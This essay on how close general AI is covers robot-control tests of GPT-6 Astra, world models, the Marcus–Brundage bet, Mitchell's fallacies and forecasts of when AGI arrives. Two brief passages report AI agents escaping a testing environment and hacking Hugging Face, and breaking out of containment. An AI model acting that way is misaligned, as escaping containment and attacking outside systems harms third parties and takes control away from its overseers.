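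Current models learn from examples instead of written rules, so the second explanation matters less than it did. Their main difficulty is probably data, because the web contains a huge amount of writing but hardly any record of the forces in people's fingers. The evolutionary explanation is also a poor guide to how long engineers will need, since evolution took a very long time to produce flight and engineers took far less.

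### From a picture to a movement

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces current methods back to two Google projects. SayCan, from 2022, used a language model only to plan. To clean up a spill, the model could list steps such as getting a rag, and it could draw on general knowledge that a placemat would make a poor rag. Separate software had to produce the movements, which proved harder than planning.

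The next year, Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. Such a model controls an arm in a loop:

1. A camera takes a picture, and the model receives it with an instruction, such as "put the mug in the sink".
2. The model produces a short series of numbers, which give the next position and rotation of the gripper.
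3. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there, and the motors move.
4. The camera takes a new picture, and the loop starts again.

The largest version of RT-2 could send a robot one to three commands a second. A mug that slips off an 80-centimetre counter hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, so the model could send at most one command in that time.

### Chores in three unfamiliar homes

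In April 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence tested a vision-language-action model, π0.5, only in places that were not in its training data. The tests used mock homes for controlled comparisons and three real homes for the most realistic trial (*π0.5*, 2025). The robot did chores such as putting dishes in the sink, wiping up spills and making a bed. The model first chose the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produced the movements.

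Its training included housework by robots in about 100 other homes. With that much variety, it did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in the test home. This suggests that a robot does not need to have seen thousands of homes to cope with the next one. The failures were often mundane. Some drawers had handles that the robot couldn't manage, its arm could block its view of the spill it was wiping, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

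Three homes is a small sample, and the robot had practised similar chores elsewhere. The coffee test could combine a new place with a machine the robot has never operated.

Results for the company's later model, π0.6, come from workplaces. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that the model ran a laundry robot without help 92 per cent of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At that rate, the laundry robot would need help for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. These results are good evidence of reliability, but a robot that works in the same laundry every day has little need to adapt to a new place.

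Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a newer test that does change the place, though only in simulation. The test has ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Before GPT-6 Astra, few roboticists would have expected general language models like these to control a robot directly.

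### GPT-6 Astra with a robot arm

In September 2026, Robocurve gave Astra control of a robot arm. Robocurve is a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but solved a precision puzzle only twice. In its 20 attempts at the puzzle, Astra had to fit a round piece into a matching hole, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

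With only twenty attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 75 per cent for the block and as high as 32 per cent for the puzzle, but the difference between the tasks is too large to be luck. A block can land anywhere in the bowl, so a small error does no harm, but the round puzzle piece has to be positioned almost exactly, which people do largely by touch. Astra chose positions for the gripper and ordinary software moved the joints, so Astra probably had little control over how hard the arm pushed.

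Claude Fable 5.1 had the same trouble with precision. Blanco (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Robots* that Fable cost $2.12 per run and Astra cost $0.94.

Roboticists were surprised that Astra could do this without special robot training. In one experiment that 虎嗅网 describes, researchers recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video. Astra then did the task with a robot arm on its first attempt. This is in-context learning applied to physical work. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists several other studies of Astra, including one that gave it demonstrations and a lasting memory of its earlier interactions.

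The robotics company Galbot tested Astra more widely. The table pairs parts of the coffee test with the closest results, in per cent. The first three results are from Galbot Team (2026), *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, and the last two are from Robocurve.

| Part of the coffee test | Nearest test of Astra | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Follow directions to the kitchen | Following a described route in simulated buildings | 92 |
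| Find the coffee | Searching simulated buildings for an object | 82 |
| Work at the counter | Simulated household tasks, sharing control with a robot model | 38.7 |
| Drop sugar into a cup | Block in a bowl, real arm | 95 |
| Fit a capsule into the machine | Round piece in a hole, real arm | 10 |

Astra also took long detours when searching for objects. Making coffee requires several of these skills in a row, so the chance of finishing the job is lower than the lowest success rate among those skills.

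Speed is another obstacle. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds to think about its next movement. When Astra controlled a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds. In Galbot's tests, direct control of an arm used about 23 million tokens per task, and sharing control with a specialised robot model reduced this to about 12 million. A practical robot may well combine a slow general model with a small fast one, which could also keep the robot safe if its internet connection failed.

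### Faster progress since September

凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a test of 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. Average success rose from 19.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, in November. The new model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in this test before. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt 143 times.

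Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks in one index. For two years, the best system's odds of outscoring π0, the leading model of October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. The index showed no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August, but performance on them has improved a great deal since then.

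On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model still fully finishes only about one in ten. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. These figures seem to include the failed attempts, so a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $12. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year if the pace since September continued, but only about a quarter at the slower two-year pace.

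The faster projection depends on three months of data, and doubling every five weeks for a year would multiply the odds by more than a thousand. Playground also suggests that AI companies have started to train their models specifically for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra does far better at robot control than its coding ability predicts. If so, part of the jump may be a one-off. The jump would also be weaker evidence of flexibility than Astra's first results, because the developers would have supplied some of the practice.

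*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence? (2026)* finds that Astra can score close to full marks on many isolated benchmarks when it has a good harness, examples in its context and enough time. Carrying skills from one task to another, recovering from failures and working safely at a reasonable cost remain difficult. These problems would matter most for a robot working in an unfamiliar place, such as a stranger's kitchen.

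### LeCun's case for a world model

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that general intelligence requires a learned model of how the physical world behaves. Such a world model predicts what will happen next:

predicted next state = f(current state, action)

To plan, a system would use f to predict the results of several actions and choose the one that leads closest to its goal. A robot could predict that pulling a tablecloth will also move the mug on top of it. LeCun argues that training a model to predict text can't produce a good enough f. Most of what people know about tablecloths and mugs never gets written down, and a model that learns which words follow others learns about descriptions of the world rather than the world itself. He would instead train systems on video to predict the important features of a scene, but not every pixel.

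The first part of the argument is convincing, because a robot that can't predict the results of its actions has to learn them by trial and error, and may break things in the process. Systems that built models of ARC-AGI-3 games while playing them show how useful such predictions can be. The second part looks weaker after 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra got better at tasks such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach and tilting a tray so that a ball rolled into a bowl, both of which require some grasp of physical cause and effect.

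Astra's success shows that a general-purpose model can acquire useful physical knowledge, but it is not a clean test of LeCun's claim. Astra learned from images as well as text, and later versions may have had practice with robots, so text alone might not have been enough.

### Possible and impossible videos

*IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a more direct test of physical understanding. A model watches videos of simulated scenes, some of which break one of four rules:

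- **Permanence:** an object continues to exist when something hides it.
- **Immutability:** an object doesn't change its shape or colour for no reason.
- **Continuity:** an object can't jump from one place to another.
- **Solidity:** an object can't pass through another one.

The method comes from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. For models that predict video, testers can measure surprise as the gap between the predicted and actual video. If a model understands solidity, this gap should be larger when a ball rolls through a wall than when it bounces off. People scored almost perfectly, but most models of 2025 scored about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

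These results don't clearly support LeCun's remedy, because models that learn from video also did poorly. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that watching may not be enough to learn intuitive physics. A baby also pushes, drops and chews things, which teaches it what its actions cause.

A low score can also come from poor vision. A language model can easily state that a ball won't pass through a brick wall, yet it may fail to detect this happening in a video, especially if it receives only a few frames. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) raises the related problem that a benchmark score alone does not fully separate a grasp of physics from a general ability to follow changes over time.

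Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to raise the scores. We don't know whether it has, because nobody seems to have published an IntPhys 2 result for the leading models of late 2026. Astra's work with robots suggests its physical understanding is well above chance, but a robot, unlike a viewer of these videos, can often correct a wrong prediction after seeing the result.

### Knowing how to make coffee

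Having a person carry out a model's instructions makes it possible to test the model's knowledge separately from motor skill. In *can claude teach me to make coffee*, from December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 directed a person who was making coffee. It made three mistakes that it could not recover from without the person's help. An experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, so Claude made one such mistake for every 2.3 minutes the job would take that person. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate, Claude would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finishing without one.

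This was one informal trial of a model that is now a year old, but it suggests that poor dexterity was only one of the obstacles to 2025 models making coffee. Knowing in general how coffee is made did not ensure that Claude could follow what was happening in a particular kitchen.

More robot data should help with both knowledge and skill. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulations and produce training data, and one researcher has already used it to turn recordings of a real robot into a simulated scene for further practice. The shortage of data may therefore ease even if Astra never controls many robots. Simulated practice will probably help less with soft or slippery objects, whose behaviour is hard to simulate.

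How much this matters for general AI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily coordination, so a system could meet either standard without being able to pick up an object. It might still lose some marks for vision if it could not tell possible events from impossible ones. Chollet's definition doesn't require a body either, but he wants to measure the kind of efficiency a system would show by learning to use an unfamiliar coffee machine in a few attempts.

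OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". A system with no body could meet that definition if physical work made up less than half of the total value, but not if it made up much more. Todd's threshold, that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, is much harder to reach without robots, because it covers the work of plumbers, nurses and cooks. Todd's threshold also depends on price and speed, since few employers would pay $115 and wait half an hour for a task a person can do in minutes.

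If general AI means the full range of mental work, a poor understanding of physical things counts against a system, even though a weak grip doesn't. A site manager may never lift a brick but has to notice that a wall is leaning and know what will happen if nobody props it up.

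## A bet on ten tasks, and earlier forecasts of the distance

In December 2024, Gary Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. They left out physical work, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware. With a year to go, AI can probably do two of the tasks and part of six others. Forecasters disagree far more widely about general AI, partly because they define it differently. Some say it is already here, and others expect it around 2050.

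### The terms of the bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, sets out a bet with unequal stakes. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if it can't. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91 per cent (20,000 ÷ 22,000). At any lower chance it favours Marcus, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how confident he was.

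A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it, for example because it wouldn't be profitable. Both men agreed that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

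### The ten tasks in December 2026

| Task | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters accurately | Partly met | Models follow text better than moving pictures |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met | Models read very well, and a whole novel fits in the context |
| Write engaging obituaries of *New York Times* quality without made-up facts | Partly met | Models invent less than they did, but their prose often needs editing |
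| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly met | Excellent at games that wait for the player |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases | Partly met | Software can check that a case exists, but not that the argument is good |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partly met | Models write large programs, but not reliably without bugs |
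| Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no help | Not met | No known example |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no help | Too vague to judge | Oscars go to scripts of finished films |
| Make Nobel-quality discoveries with little or no help | Partly met | Major proofs, but people chose most of the problems |
| Turn proofs in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check | Probably met | Very long proofs now exist in Lean |

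The verdicts on films, novels, obituaries, briefs, books and screenplays are the least certain because they are inferred from related abilities rather than from trials of the tasks themselves.

The evidence on video games has changed quickly. In early 2026, Todd noted that the leading models couldn't finish a children's Pokémon game. By September, Latent Space was listing Pokémon among the usual demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra, which also learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But those games wait for each move, while many commercial games require quick reactions. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, during 2027. If he is right, AI will complete this task just before the deadline.

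Whether AI passes the programming task depends on how strictly the judges read "bug-free". Latent Space's writers used Astra to build a dozen tools for their own use and a working but incomplete replacement for two commercial programming services. These results are impressive. A programmer who averaged one bug in every 10,000 lines would write a flawless 10,000-line program only 37 per cent of the time. Few professionals have a bug rate that low, so a literal reading would hold AI to a higher standard than people.

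For the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage later specified that the AI must correctly convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas. The papers may rely only on results already, or nearly, in the libraries of computer-checked mathematics. A system that converted 97 per cent of such papers correctly would still fail this test almost half the time. Even an astonishing individual success, such as the Riemann proof, therefore makes a pass likely but doesn't guarantee it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician whose objections led to the new wording, has since lost a bet of his own. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal.

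The discovery task is the hardest to assess. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists results from ten days in November, including the Riemann proof and a candidate theory of quantum gravity, but adds that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He may be right about that proof, but other results needed less guidance. For example, Physical Superintelligence's system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. The judges would still have to decide what counts as "Nobel-caliber" in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, and whether a discovery has changed a field, which can take decades to become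 clear.

### Who is ahead

If the deadline were today, Marcus would almost certainly win. Brundage would need the judges to accept every task that AI has met or partly met, which would give him exactly the eight he needs. His main problem is the three tasks about prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries, because he would lose if AI failed all three, even if it did everything else. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. Forecasters on the same site gave AI a 99 per cent chance of mastering the task about novels before 2030 and a 90 per cent chance of mastering the proofs.

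At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had solved any. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) said that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. He called Astra impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended work. Brundage does not seem to have published his own count of the tasks solved.

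A count of zero by December seems too low. It also fits poorly with the terms of the bet, which depend on what is feasible rather than what somebody has demonstrated. But whoever wins, the bet is a poor test of general AI. One reader commented under the announcement that prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries would show far more ability than general AI requires, since hardly anybody can produce even one of them. The tasks also don't directly test whether a system keeps a skill for months, so an AI could pass all ten and still lack an ability that every office worker has.

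### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued that people underestimate how far away general AI is. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the assumption that any improvement in computer programs is a step along a continuous path to general AI. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

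In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists this as the first of four fallacies that she thinks lead to overconfident forecasts. Her examples of supposed first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3, which someone had called a step toward general intelligence.

She was right about Deep Blue, which played superb chess and led to very little outside it. But GPT-3 looks like a real step, though it was hard to be sure of that in 2021. Later models of the same broad type write software, prove theorems and control robot arms. Unlike Deep Blue's method, GPT-3's also worked on tasks that its developers did not have in mind, which is the useful test of a method.

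Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. He points out that the proof relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which would be of little use in biology or business. His point about Lean is fair, but the comparison doesn't fit Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude also does many other kinds of work.

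The first-step fallacy still applies to abilities that don't improve when others do. For example, better reasoning within one session doesn't by itself give a model lasting memory. But the fallacy is only a reason to treat early success as weak evidence that general AI is close. It isn't evidence that general AI is far away, since a real first step would look much the same.

### Mitchell's other three fallacies

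Another fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming, despite Moravec's observation, that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. Researchers at DeepMind called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", but Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for AI. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that developers could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

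This warning has held up best. Models can now do mathematics that takes specialists years, but they still struggle to fit a round piece into a hole, and Epoch's office trial found many faults in taste and judgement that a good employee would notice immediately. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* that he was sure an eight-year-old can do something trivial that Astra can't. The warning also applies to sceptics who treated hard mathematics as a distant milestone, since it turned out to be easier for AI than much ordinary work.

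The third fallacy concerns names. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to prove. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested a label like "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still believe the program understood something. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of benchmarks. By 2021, programs had outscored people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which led to headlines that AI understood language better than people do, although the test covered only a very limited part of that ability.

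The name ARC-AGI is easy to misread in the same way, as Marcus pointed out when Astra almost got full marks. Names can also make people underestimate a system. Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" assumes a limit, just as the name "UNDERSTAND" assumes an ability, and it led some people to expect much less than the models went on to do.

Finally, Mitchell argues that AI researchers wrongly treat intelligence as something that happens entirely in the brain. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who predicted that computers would need trillions of connections to understand documents at a human level, and that better hardware would provide them. Mitchell replies that human thought depends on the body, emotions and social life, and that nobody knows whether intelligence can be separated from these. She therefore doubts that a machine could be superintelligent while lacking basic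 common sense, like the AI in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips.

Events have gone against this argument more than the others. Models without bodies have made original discoveries, and Astra could control a robot arm without special training. But very capable models can still have poor judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which no sensible employee would have done during a test. These systems are not superintelligent, so Mitchell could still be right about the extreme case. Robots' continuing difficulties suggest that a body matters for physical skills, even if it isn't necessary for mathematics.

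At the end of her paper, Mitchell said that machines would need the core knowledge of objects, space and other agents that babies have, and that nobody yet knew how to give it to them. Five years later, Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, which are built on that kind of knowledge. The games are far simpler than a baby's world, but Astra still learned them much sooner than her paper would have led most readers to expect.

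### Optimists and sceptics who were wrong

Mitchell has plenty of evidence of overconfidence. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019, Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. He later said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a forecast that *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

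One of her examples is a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg of DeepMind that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. He may turn out to be wrong by a few years, a much smaller error than Simon's, which was at least 46 years.

The sceptics' mistakes are more recent. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected general AI soon. Their milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at nearly human speed. Both conceded in 2023. AI has since won the gold medal, but robots still find washing dishes difficult, as Mitchell would have predicted.

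In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to worry: AI agents breaking out of containment, and AI solving the Clay Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. Both have now happened, and he is impatient with people who then name a new sign. A sceptic can reasonably decide that an old test was a bad one, but anyone who expected AI to fail it for decades should also be less confident in their next prediction. Even Aaronson's own circle was slow to adjust. At a dinner in November, someone asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away, and he woke up the next morning to news of the proof.

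In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd found that his own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

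This record is good evidence about short-term progress, but it doesn't settle when general AI will arrive. Forecasts that anyone can score after 18 months tend to be about things that are easy to measure, such as benchmark results. A forecaster could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that ordinary jobs will take decades to automate.

### From "already here" to 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one of the most precise surveys. In April and May, the institute asked a panel about a commercially available AI that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

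The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047. News reports often leave out the "if". Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen by 2100, the experts' figures imply that the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

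The panel's short-term forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected the best AI to have an 80 per cent time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model in May, before the survey closed. The median expert also gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Naam's extrapolation for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Even a third of that would exceed eight hours, so AI has probably passed that milestone already.

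Individual forecasters tend to expect general AI sooner. In October 2025, before nearly all the results of 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said it was about a decade away because agents still lacked too many abilities, including continual learning, to do an employee's work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that general AI could arrive in five years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks it totally wrong to say that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

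OpenAI's Greg Brockman made the boldest claim when he welcomed reporters to the AGI era at a briefing. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at that briefing. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it the same thing, while suggesting that AGI was "sort of" here or at least close. Walsh notes that OpenAI has a financial reason to say it has succeeded, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Brockman's claim adds little to the scores OpenAI published with it, because no test could show it to be wrong.

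The table puts the forecasts in order of date.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | "AGI era", with no fixed test | Now |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| Khoja, 2025 | Over 95 per cent on the ten-ability test | Even chance by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Hassabis, early 2026 | AGI | Around 2031, as a possibility |
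| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can do an employee's work | Around 2035 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if this century |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

Much of the gap between Brockman and the panel comes from their different milestones. Brockman could be right that Astra deserves the name AGI under some loose definition, even if the panel is right that no AI will beat top professionals in every office job for decades. The panel's standard is very strict, because a single occupation, such as psychotherapy or diplomacy, could delay the date by years after AI had mastered all the others.

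Kokotajlo and Erdil, who debated each other in November, are also closer than their dates suggest. Their dates are 13 years apart but refer to different milestones. Both estimated the chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo above 50. Those estimates differ substantially, but they agreed that either is high enough to require a serious plan.

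Different definitions can't explain the whole spread of forecasts, however, because some of the hardest milestones have the earliest dates. Superintelligence would presumably satisfy the panel's definition, at least once it was cheap enough, yet Kokotajlo expects it 23 years before the median expert expects AI to beat top professionals. Kokotajlo and the panel must also disagree about the speed of progress, and especially about whether AI that does AI research will greatly accelerate it.

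They may also disagree about how much easier clean, checkable work is for AI than messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) calls this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting general AI. Someone who thinks the gap is small can extend the trend in software tasks to most office jobs and get a date within a few years. If the gap is large, the trend is little help in predicting when AI will be able to manage a difficult client or a year-long project.
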